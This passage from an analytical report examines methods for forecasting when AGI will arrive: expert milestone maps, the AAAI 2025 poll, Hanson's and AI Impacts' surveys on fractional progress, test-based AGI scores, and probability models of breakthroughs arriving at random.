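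Suppose that flexible memory takes 30 years instead of ten. After 39 years the teams have reached one milestone out of seven, and after 50 they have reached all seven. Anyone who extrapolated from the count in year 39 would have expected the rest to take centuries. Such dependencies make the number of milestones reached a poor measure of the time remaining, even when the list is complete.

The calculation assumes that each arrow marks a strict requirement. In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, an arrow may mean only that progress on one ability helps with another. If so, some of the five abilities might arrive without flexible memory. The number of arrows, like the length of a list, also depends on how finely the experts divide the problem. Someone who merged learning from changing data with continual learning would give flexible memory four outgoing arrows instead of five. Researchers with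 a different approach might also draw the arrows differently, and Adams and colleagues refused to order their competencies for the same reason. Cremer and Whittlestone called their map "far from definitive". It has no dates, and they acknowledged that once researchers reached a canary, the later milestones might follow too quickly for the warning to be useful.

### The AAAI poll of 2025

A later poll put the optimists' question to a much larger group. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). According to AIhub, a news site about AI research, the panel's 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics and drew on a survey with 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies.

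The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered every current approach, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models.

A researcher who expected one modest new algorithm to produce AGI within two years could have given the same answer as one who expected it to take five great discoveries over a century. The 76% therefore supports McCarthy's premise that something is missing, but doesn't show how much. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If developers reach AGI through many small changes to the methods of 2025, the two sides could still disagree about whether that counts as scaling up those methods. One respondent in five works for a company, so the sample may underrepresent the people who train the largest systems.

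The gaps the panel named differed little from those in Cremer's earlier interviews. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel listed long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Cremer's list also included continual learning and causal reasoning, as well as flexible memory, which is close to the panel's memory problem. The panel did not list grammar or reading comprehension, which some of her experts had named.

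### Why experts may be poor judges of the distance

Expertise in building AI may not include expertise in forecasting it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) bases this argument on research by the psychologist James Shanteau and others, who found that the quality of expert judgment depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone forecasting AGI is predicting a unique event and may wait decades for feedback.

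Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that people can finish with enough effort and resources, and managers are often quite good at estimating how long it will take, at least for projects in which they are not directly involved. Insight requires an unexpected idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody has a good way to predict when it will be proved. If building AI involves one or more problems of that kind, forecasts of its date are much less reliable. An expert who says that breakthroughs are missing therefore also gives a reason to distrust any exact date he predicts for them.

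Their evidence came from a collection of 257 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

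AI Impacts later cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person, among other entries, and adding some that were missing, which left 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, forecasts from before and after 2000 look about equally far ahead, although six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. The year of a forecast has a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of years the forecaster expected to wait, so the predicted dates moved later as the decades passed.

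In the revised data, forecast dates also depend on which experts are included. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members. Survey dates tended to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. A workshop of AGI researchers, like the one in Knoxville, draws on the more optimistic group.

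All of this evidence concerns dates, so it does not show that experts are bad at naming what their systems cannot do, which they learn from their daily work. Cremer and Whittlestone relied on this difference when they advised against asking machine learning researchers for the milestones on the way to human-level AI. They recommended asking those researchers about the limitations of their methods, and asking psychologists which human capacities machines lack.

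### Whether naming the gaps helps

Breaking the problem into named gaps could also improve forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues thought experts could do better by decomposing the problem as far as possible, and that the best predictions probably came from well-decomposed models. Naming the gaps also gives forecasters some of the feedback they lack, since others can check a forecast about a single ability long before AGI arrives.

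One of Armstrong and colleagues' own case studies shows that a forecast can fail even when it divides the problem well. In 1955 McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They had practical experience with computers or the mathematics behind them, and divided the problem into parts such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. They expected ten people to make a significant advance on at least one of these parts in two months. Armstrong and colleagues judged the plan well decomposed and, by the standards of the time, more credible than almost any other forecast. It was badly wrong because every part was far harder than it looked.

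Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that this optimism would fade, partly by pointing to a pattern of early successes that led to grand claims and then to disappointment. Breaking the problem into parts did not help the Dartmouth group, because they underestimated every part by assuming that what is easy for people would be easy for machines. Feedback on individual gaps can correct such an error, but only over time.

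## Asking researchers how far their subfield has come

Robin Hanson asked experienced researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in twenty years, and then worked out how long the rest would take at the same pace.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, before he became an economist. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. In a post on that occasion, *AI Progress Estimate*, he compared "how far have we come in last twenty years" with "how far we have to go to reach human level abilities". For the areas of probability he knew best, he guessed that researchers had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities from where they stood twenty years earlier, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.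 Until 2017 he kept asking experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events the same question, and added their answers to the post.

In October 2013 he added a rule that people should judge their field "as it was conceived twenty years ago", because anyone looking back can define the field around the areas that made great progress. The first five experts he named answered before he published the rule, so they may not have followed it.

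The last column of the table shows how many years remained, counting from each answer, if the pace stayed constant.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and conference colleagues | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
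| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years before | No answer | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Speech recognition and translation | "Not usable to usable" | No answer | None implied |
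| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years before | No answer | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
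| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists Hall's answer as 1%, although Hanson recorded less than 1%. It also notes that Norvig's answer is hard to fit into the framework, since he described what the programs had become good for and gave no percentage.

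Everyone who answered the question about pace in 2012 saw steady progress. Four people who answered it between 2014 and 2016 saw acceleration, and three of them said it had occurred only in the previous few years.

### From a fraction to a date

Naive extrapolation assumes a constant pace. If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years, which leaves T/f − T years remaining. With T = 20, an answer of 5% means 400 years in total and 380 remaining, while 10% means 200 in total and 180 remaining.

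AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this formula to each of Hanson's answers and subtracted the years between the answer and 2020. The median result was 372 years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces this figure, since the formula gives 380 years and eight of them had passed by 2020.

Hanson used the same reasoning in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future where software emulations of human brains run the economy. That scenario requires emulations to arrive well before ordinary AI. He estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, which matches the total times for answers of 10% and 5%. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer still, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields.

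When the fraction is small, a slight change in it changes the forecast a lot. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds 100 years, while answering 19% instead of 20% adds about five. Most of Hanson's experts gave round numbers. If one of them thought the fraction was about 7%, the forecast would be 266 years, but rounding to 5% would make it 380 and rounding to 10% would make it 180.

### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with three colleagues, asked a larger group a version of the question for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. A random subset of the respondents received the question about fractional progress.

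AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked participants which area they had worked in longest and for how long. They then considered three levels of progress: (A) where the area was when they started, (B) where it was now, and (C) where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". They estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. Unlike Hanson, AI Impacts did not ask about a fixed twenty-year period and had no rule about using the area's old definition.

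AI Impacts received 111 answers and used 107, leaving out people who said their area had already reached human level. It extrapolated from each answer as before, with T as the number of years the respondent had worked in the area.

| Group | Number of answers | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| All in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
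| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

AI Impacts also compared people who named all of machine learning as their area with people who named a narrower one, such as robotics. The median was 32 years for the first group and 44 for the second. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do. The comparison is also unreliable, since the groups supposedly had 69 and 70 members, which adds up to 139 rather than 107.

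The overall median of 2056 matches the median answer when respondents were asked directly for the year with a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But AI Impacts found that people asked for the chance of such machines within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. People asked when machines could do every occupation put the 50% point 90 years away. In the questionnaire, which survives as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the question about dates also came before the one about fractions, so some respondents may have chosen a fraction that fitted the date they had just given.

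### Why veterans implied later dates

Hanson suggested that his results differed from the survey's because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. The eight veterans in the survey did imply a much longer wait than the newcomers, but eight is a very small sample. AI Impacts suggested that most of the progress may have happened recently, so that newcomers had seen only the fast part, or that newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen.

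Recent acceleration probably accounts for only part of the gap. A newcomer with five years of experience and a veteran with twenty could both know exactly how far their field has come and still extrapolate different waits, because the veteran's average includes earlier, slower years. If the pace doubles every ten years, the average pace over the last five years is about 1.6 times the average over the last twenty, so the veteran's extrapolated wait is about 1.6 times as long. If the pace doubles every five years, it is about 2.1 times as long. In the survey, the extrapolated wait from 2016 was 146 years for those with at least twenty years in their area and 28 years for those with under ten, a ratio of roughly five.

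A simpler explanation is that researchers may tend to pick a modest-sounding percentage however long they have worked, in which case the extrapolated date would mostly reflect the length of their careers rather than the quality of their judgment. Grace and colleagues report a median career length of six years. If a respondent with six years in an area put progress at 13%, the extrapolated date for human-level performance would be 2056, the median for the whole group. If a respondent with twenty years put it at 12%, the date would be about 2162, the median for the veterans. The two medians could therefore come from people who gave almost the same percentage.

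Grace and colleagues also found that seniority, measured in years since starting a doctorate, did not predict the dates people gave when asked directly. If senior researchers had a better sense of how hard the remaining problems were, we would expect their dates to differ too. Hanson's answer to this objection depends on how people think about distant events.

### Hanson's case for asking veterans

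In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson agreed that researchers typically say 40 or 50 years when asked about AI in general. He did not think anyone should believe them, because they gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs. He argued that machines would take the jobs if they could do everything more cheaply.

He explained the inconsistency with construal-level theory from psychology, which holds that people thinking about something abstract and distant tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, they are confident that they will have a happy marriage, but much less sure how the next week with a particular partner will go. People asked about AI in general are prone to think this way, but a researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years knows which obstacles remain.

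Experience also gives people a sense of how varied the remaining problems are. Researchers in the 1960s thought that a program able to play chess would be able to do anything. Hanson thinks a veteran looking at AlphaGo would list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than other tasks, while someone with less experience would be tempted to conclude that researchers were close to AGI.

Hanson called his method an outside view, which means forecasting from comparable past cases rather than from the workings of the case at hand (an inside view). His method is only partly an outside view. The years elapsed are on record, but the fraction of the distance covered depends on a judgment about how much remains, which a veteran has to imagine as anyone else does.

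The choice of experts is another weakness. Open Philanthropy classed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" among samples without objective selection criteria. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's book, reports a similar complaint from the blogger Scott Alexander that Hanson had passed over surveys with validated methods in favor of informal ones that suited his biases. The post takes neither side, noting that careful sampling and the outside view guard against different errors and that good forecasters balance inside and outside views. It gives Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of ordinary AI, assuming he is right about emulations.

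Hanson also qualified his argument, telling AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while the field remains in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. Answers about twenty years of progress cannot show whether a regime is about to end, and may give only weak evidence that one has recently begun. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who saw acceleration only in the last few years, may have noticed such a change, but their percentages average it with the slower years that came before.

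### What happens if progress accelerates

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while only 10% chose the first half. Naive extrapolation ignores this acceleration, and including it can have a very large effect on the forecast.

A subfield that has covered 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years needs another 180 years at a constant pace. If the pace instead doubles every ten years, the last two decades contributed about 3.3% and 6.7%, and the next three will contribute about 13%, 27% and 53%. The total is then slightly over 100%, so the subfield reaches human level in about 30 years. If the pace doubles every five years, it takes about 16 years.

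If D is the number of years in which the pace doubles, the general formula for the years remaining is

D × log₂[1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (1 − 2^(−20/D))].

Applied to the range of answers that Hanson received, it gives the following waits in years.

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 10 years | Pace doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 | 21 |
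| 10% | 180 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 11 |

The forecasts of an expert who says 1% and one who says 20% differ by 1,900 years if the pace is constant, but by 42 years if it doubles every ten years. The forecast then depends much more on the rate of acceleration than on the fraction, and neither Hanson nor the survey measured that rate.

AI Impacts asked only which half of the period had seen faster progress. A researcher whose subfield moved 10% faster in the second decade than in the first would have given the same answer as one whose subfield moved four times as fast. If both subfields had covered 10% of the distance by then, and each kept speeding up by the same factor every decade, the first would need about 99 more years and the second about 16.

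The answer also depends on the period chosen. Hanson saw no acceleration over twenty years, but thought it fair to say that progress had slowed over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A single breakthrough makes a field seem to slow down if it falls near the start of the period, or speed up if it falls near the end.

Even steady progress may depend on growing resources. In the 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts told participants that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and asked how much less progress they would have expected if it had become only five times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less. It was also 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much, which the questionnaire compared to conceptual insights arriving half as often, but only 30% less if there had been half as many researchers. These respondents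 thought the pace of progress depended on both ideas and hardware.

If so, a forecast of 372 years at the old pace assumes that hardware will keep improving at the old rate for that long. At a factor of 20 per decade, the cost of a computation would fall by a factor of about 10⁴⁸. Nothing suggests that engineers can achieve this, and evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation than such machines would provide. Either progress will slow when hardware stops improving, or each improvement in hardware will have to bring a subfield closer to human level than the last one did. A forecaster who thinks, as McCarthy did, that computers are already fast enough could dismiss this calculation, but would still need a reason to expect ideas to keep arriving at a constant pace for centuries.

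### Whether the distance has a unit

Naive extrapolation also assumes that experts can measure the distance to human level, but their answers suggest they do not share a scale. Cardie said that language processing had come 20% of the way, and Kautz, three years later, said 10%. Extrapolating from their answers gives waits of 80 and 180 years. Faltings and Kautz said that constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that obey a set of rules, had reached or passed human level twenty years before. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said 10%. She may have had a broader skill in mind, such as working out which rules apply.

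Estimates of how far a subfield has come also depend on which measure of performance is used. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true of the video and 7.9% as describing an important event in it. If people would score almost 100% on both measures, no program could do the task at all twenty years earlier, and progress continues at the same average rate, then programs would take another 55 years to match people on truth and about 230 years on importance.

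These percentages are hardest to interpret for people who think AGI requires only a few breakthroughs. "5% of the way" could mean that researchers have found fifty of a thousand insights of similar size, but it doesn't correspond to any whole number of insights out of five. If only a few insights are needed, a subfield that has made little visible progress may be one idea away from human level. Hanson does not think it is, because he expects intelligence to consist of many small tools and progress to come mostly in small steps. His percentages make the most sense to people who already share that view.

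### Which subfields AGI needs

AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Other choices lead to very different dates. If AGI needed only the most advanced of Hanson's subfields, it would already exist, since constraint satisfaction was past human level in the 1990s. Requiring every subfield would put AGI almost 4,000 years away, when AI would reach human level at producing explanations that people can understand. AI Impacts acknowledged that a few subfields might be enough for people to call the result AGI, and that AGI might also need subfields that did not exist yet.

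*AGI Timelines* drew a useful distinction between subfields that are tasks, such as vision or language, and subfields that are strategies for building intelligence, such as genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating mutation and natural selection. A system may need to do well at most tasks, so the median is a reasonable guide for those subfields, and the slower ones may matter even more. But only one strategy has to succeed, and it can make the others obsolete, so slow progress in an abandoned strategy is no evidence that AGI is far away. Hanson's list seems to mix both kinds, but the post noted that the answers for each were fairly similar, which makes his median somewhat more plausible.

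The same distinction affects his rule about old definitions, which stops experts from counting only the areas that turned out well. But the post argued that some changes in how researchers divide up AI reflect greater wisdom as well as fashion, and that many subfields of twenty years earlier were probably dead ends. Judging progress by those subfields makes the whole field look slower than it is.

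The 2016 survey had the opposite problem. It covered people publishing at machine learning conferences during a boom in the field, many of whom had joined an area because it was doing well. It had no respondents from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. The two surveys therefore differ in both the areas they cover and how long their respondents had worked.

### From a late date to a probability

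Naive extrapolation gives a single date for each answer, and a forecaster still has to decide how to spread probability around it. One option, which Hanson discussed with AI Impacts, is to assume the same chance of AGI each year until it arrives. If the average wait is two centuries, that chance is half a percent per year, or almost 10% over the next twenty years. This produces the long, flat distribution typical of the breakthrough view.

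Hanson thought this made an early arrival too likely. If progress comes in many small steps, the total time should be within perhaps 10% of the average. A field that took many years to get halfway is then very unlikely to finish in the next five. On this view, the forecast is late but has a fairly definite peak. It flattens again once a forecaster allows for the large disagreements between experts about where their fields stand.

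### Scoring progress with tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to replace such judgments with tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

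OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart. The last column is a naive extrapolation from their scores, showing how many more years each domain would need if progress continued at the same pace.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |
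| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | No progress |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | No progress |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | No progress |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **3.5** |

Extrapolating the total puts AGI in early 2029, and extrapolating the median domain gives a date about half a year earlier. But three domains had not improved, so at this pace a system that needs all ten would never arrive. A third of the gain came from image and sound processing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely and which developers can add only once. Hendrycks and colleagues did not extrapolate from their scores and wrote only that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, because of problems such as hallucination and continual learning.

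Their method has a clear advantage over Hanson's question because outsiders can check the parts. Anyone can test whether a system remembers a grocery list from an earlier conversation or knows that "tref" rhymes with "gref". The domains also come from a theory that predates the systems, so, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a developer cannot pass by picking the abilities at which its system excels. Hanson's rule about old definitions had a similar purpose. The same paper notes that although the theory originated independently, Hendrycks and colleagues later chose the tests and weights specifically for AI.

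The score still depends partly on judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to give different scores. They also acknowledged that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 52%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that a system that cannot store memories can still collect points for speed, as though speed made up for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

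Some points are also harder to gain than others, as are some items on researchers' lists. If the memory storage score stays at zero until someone has a new idea and then rises quickly, past scores can't be used to predict when the rise will begin.

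## The mathematics of breakthroughs that arrive at random

Forecasters who distrust the judgments of distance that Hanson's method requires can instead treat the missing ideas as random arrivals and calculate how long a given number of them should take. A participant in a 2011 forum thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, proposed an early version. It modeled AI development as a series of breakthroughs, which were unpredictable insights about algorithms or processors that each let the project move to the next step. Each step would take a random time with the same average, and all the steps together would take 50 years on average.

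The running example below assumes that AGI needs five breakthroughs and that they arrive once a decade on average, so the average wait is also 50 years. Figures without a named source are this report's own calculations from textbook formulas, not figures published by forecasters.

### Waiting for one breakthrough

In a Poisson process, events occur independently of one another at a given average rate. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a breakthrough in any year. Together they average 0.1 breakthroughs a year, and because each person's chance is small and independent of the others', their breakthroughs form very nearly a Poisson process. "Random" here means that the forecaster cannot predict when discoveries will happen, even if they have causes. Economists have long modeled innovation this way. In 1992, Aghion and Howitt used a Poisson process with a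 constant rate, according to *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025).

If λ is the arrival rate, the chance of exactly k breakthroughs in t years is

e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of one per decade, a given decade has a 37% chance of none, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more.

Setting k to zero gives the chance that no breakthrough has arrived by year t, which is e^(−λt). The wait for the next breakthrough therefore follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 1/λ and a median of about 0.69/λ. If AGI needed a single breakthrough of a kind that comes on average once in 50 years, its hazard rate would be 2% a year, as in the earlier example that began in 2010. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the wait would again be about 5, 35 and 115 years. The process is memoryless, so after 30 years without the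 breakthrough, the expected wait would still be another 50 years.

Researchers can test for a constant hazard rate only when an event happens many times, so they can't run the test on AGI, which will arrive only once. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord looked for a constant rate in the failures of AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and his results suggested that agents do fail at a constant rate as they work through a task. Ord later reported on a paper by Gus Hamilton in which agents did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

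### Several breakthroughs in a row

If AGI needs n breakthroughs, the wait is the sum of n exponential waits. It follows an Erlang distribution, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. AGI is still missing at year t if fewer than n breakthroughs have arrived, which has probability

P(T > t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

If n breakthroughs are needed and they arrive at random at an average rate λ, the mean time until the last one is n/λ and the standard deviation is √n/λ. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√n, so the forecast becomes proportionally more precise as the number of breakthroughs rises.

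In the running example, the standard deviation is 22 years, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 24, 47 and 80 years. The most likely date is around year 40. AGI has a 0.4% chance of arriving in the first decade and a 3% chance of taking more than a century. With a single breakthrough and the same 50-year average, those chances would be 18% and 14%.

The difference comes from the hazard rate. AGI can arrive next year only if exactly four of the five breakthroughs have already happened, so the hazard rate equals the arrival rate multiplied by the chance that exactly four have happened. It is about 0.15% a year in year 10, 4% in year 50 and 6.5% in year 100, and it approaches 10%. Another participant in the 2011 thread described a similar hazard rate, which starts low and then levels off, and noted that it can produce a gamma distribution (the family that includes the Erlang) with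 a peak in the future.

The next table keeps the average at 50 years and changes the number of breakthroughs.

| Breakthroughs needed | Average gap (years) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 35 | 115 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 42 | 97 | 71% |
| 5 | 10 | 24 | 47 | 80 | 45% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 36 | 49 | 65 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 44 | 50 | 57 | 10% |

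Hanson's belief that the total time should fall within perhaps 10% of the average corresponds to about 100 equal steps. The range narrows as steps are added because of the law of large numbers. If the average total is held at 50 years, adding steps means averaging over more independent waits, and such averages settle near their expected value. One commenter in the thread asked whether the narrowing was just this law, and the reply incorrectly said that the law had nothing to do with it.

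A forecaster who knew that AGI needed five breakthroughs, arriving at random at an average rate of one per decade, would be uncertain of the date by a few decades. The chance of AGI arriving within McCarthy's "5 years" would be about 0.02%, and a wait of his "500 years" would be practically impossible. To get a forecast as wide as McCarthy's, a forecaster also has to be unsure of the number of breakthroughs or their rate.

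### Not knowing how many, or how fast

Suppose that each breakthrough has a one in five chance of being the last one AGI needs. The number needed then follows a geometric distribution with a mean of five. Breakthroughs still come at 0.1 a year, so the last one arrives at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year. The wait is exponential again, with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of about 5, 35 and 115 years. Its average is still 50 years, but the most likely arrival is now in the first year rather than around year 40.

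The geometric distribution is an extreme way to express ignorance. One is the most likely number of breakthroughs, yet however many researchers have already made, the forecaster always expects to need five more. Such a person never sees any progress. Someone who thought every number from one to nine equally likely would have the same average of five but would get percentiles of about 9, 45 and 97 years. In general, the variance of the wait is

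(mean of n + variance of n) / λ²

which gives a standard deviation of 22 years if the number is certainly five, 34 years if it is equally likely to be anything from one to nine, and 50 years if it is geometric.

Ignorance of the rate has a larger effect. Let r be the overall rate at which AGI-completing breakthroughs arrive, and suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about r is itself exponential with a mean of 1/50 a year. The chance of no AGI by year t is the average of e^(−rt) over all possible values of r:

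P(T > t) = ∫₀^∞ 50e^(−50r) × e^(−rt) dr = 1/(1 + t/50)

The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 6, 50 and 450 years. The distribution has an infinite mean and a heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than an exponential.

The mean is infinite because the forecaster gives some probability to rates close to zero. There is a 10% chance that the average wait is more than 500 years, a 1% chance that it is more than 5,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the wait is about ten times less likely, so each adds roughly 115 years to the overall average, and there is no limit to the number of increases. The mean is therefore a useless summary of this model, in which AGI is still certain to arrive eventually and has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years.

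A forecaster who is less uncertain about the rate gets a much less extreme result. If r follows a gamma distribution and its standard deviation is 45% of its mean instead of 100%, the percentiles are about 5, 37 and 146 years and the mean is 62.5. Those are close to the figures for a known rate. The extreme tail appears only when the forecaster gives serious weight to the possibility that the rate is many times lower than expected.

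The next table compares kinds of uncertainty. In the row with five breakthroughs and an unknown rate, the rate at which individual breakthroughs arrive has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 a year.

| Number needed | Rate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Known | 24 | 47 | 80 | 50 |
| One to nine, equally likely | Known | 9 | 45 | 97 | 50 |
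| Geometric, mean five | Known | 5 | 35 | 115 | 50 |
| Five | Unknown | 17 | 67 | 470 | Infinite |
| Geometric, mean five | Unknown | 6 | 50 | 450 | Infinite |

Uncertainty about the number of missing breakthroughs mainly raises the chance that AGI arrives early, because it might need only one or two. The long tail, in which AGI takes centuries, comes from uncertainty about the rate of breakthroughs. Even a perfect list of the missing breakthroughs can therefore do little to shorten that tail.

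When the rate is unknown, the estimated chance of AGI per year also falls as the wait grows. The statistics paper *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) gives the general rule that a mixture's hazard rate is the average of its components' hazard rates, weighted by each component's share of the cases that have survived so far. Here the components are the possible values of r. Each has a constant hazard rate, but years without AGI make the high rates less plausible, so the average falls. After t years it is 1/(50 + t), which is 2% a year at the start, 1% after 50 years and 0.2% after 450. After 50 years without AGI, the median further wait is 100 years.

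This is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to last longer still. Ord (2023) showed in *The Lindy Effect* that a constant or even rising hazard rate can produce the effect if the size of the rate is uncertain. Laplace's rule of succession also lowers the chance of success as failures accumulate. Tom Davidson applied this rule to AGI in 2021, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

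### How much a long wait should change a forecast

Participants in the 2011 thread asked when people should start to doubt that AI will ever appear if it keeps failing to. They used what psychologists call the hope function, which Falk and Lipson (1994) studied in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with situations such as waiting for a bus that may not be coming. As a search keeps failing, the chance of success on the next try can rise even while the chance of ever succeeding falls.

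The thread's breakthrough model assumes a 90% chance, as of 2000, that AI would eventually arrive, with an average wait of 50 years if it did. The table shows how that probability should fall as years pass without AI. The columns for one and five breakthroughs give the thread's results, and the last column repeats the calculation for an unknown overall rate.

| No AI by | One breakthrough | Five breakthroughs | Unknown rate |
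|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 83% | 88% | 85% |
| 2050 | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| 2080 | 65% | 47% | 78% |
| 2099 | 55% | 22% | 75% |
| 2150 | 30% | 0.8% | 69% |

With five breakthroughs, if AI has not arrived by 2050, confidence that it ever will falls from 90% to 80%. The chance that it arrives within the next ten years rises from 0.3% to 28%, because several of the five breakthroughs have probably happened by then. After 2050, confidence that AI will ever arrive collapses. If the rate is unknown, 150 years without AI reduce that confidence only to 69%, because the forecaster allowed for very low rates from the start. A flat forecast is therefore hard to refute by waiting, though that is not a strong reason to accept it.

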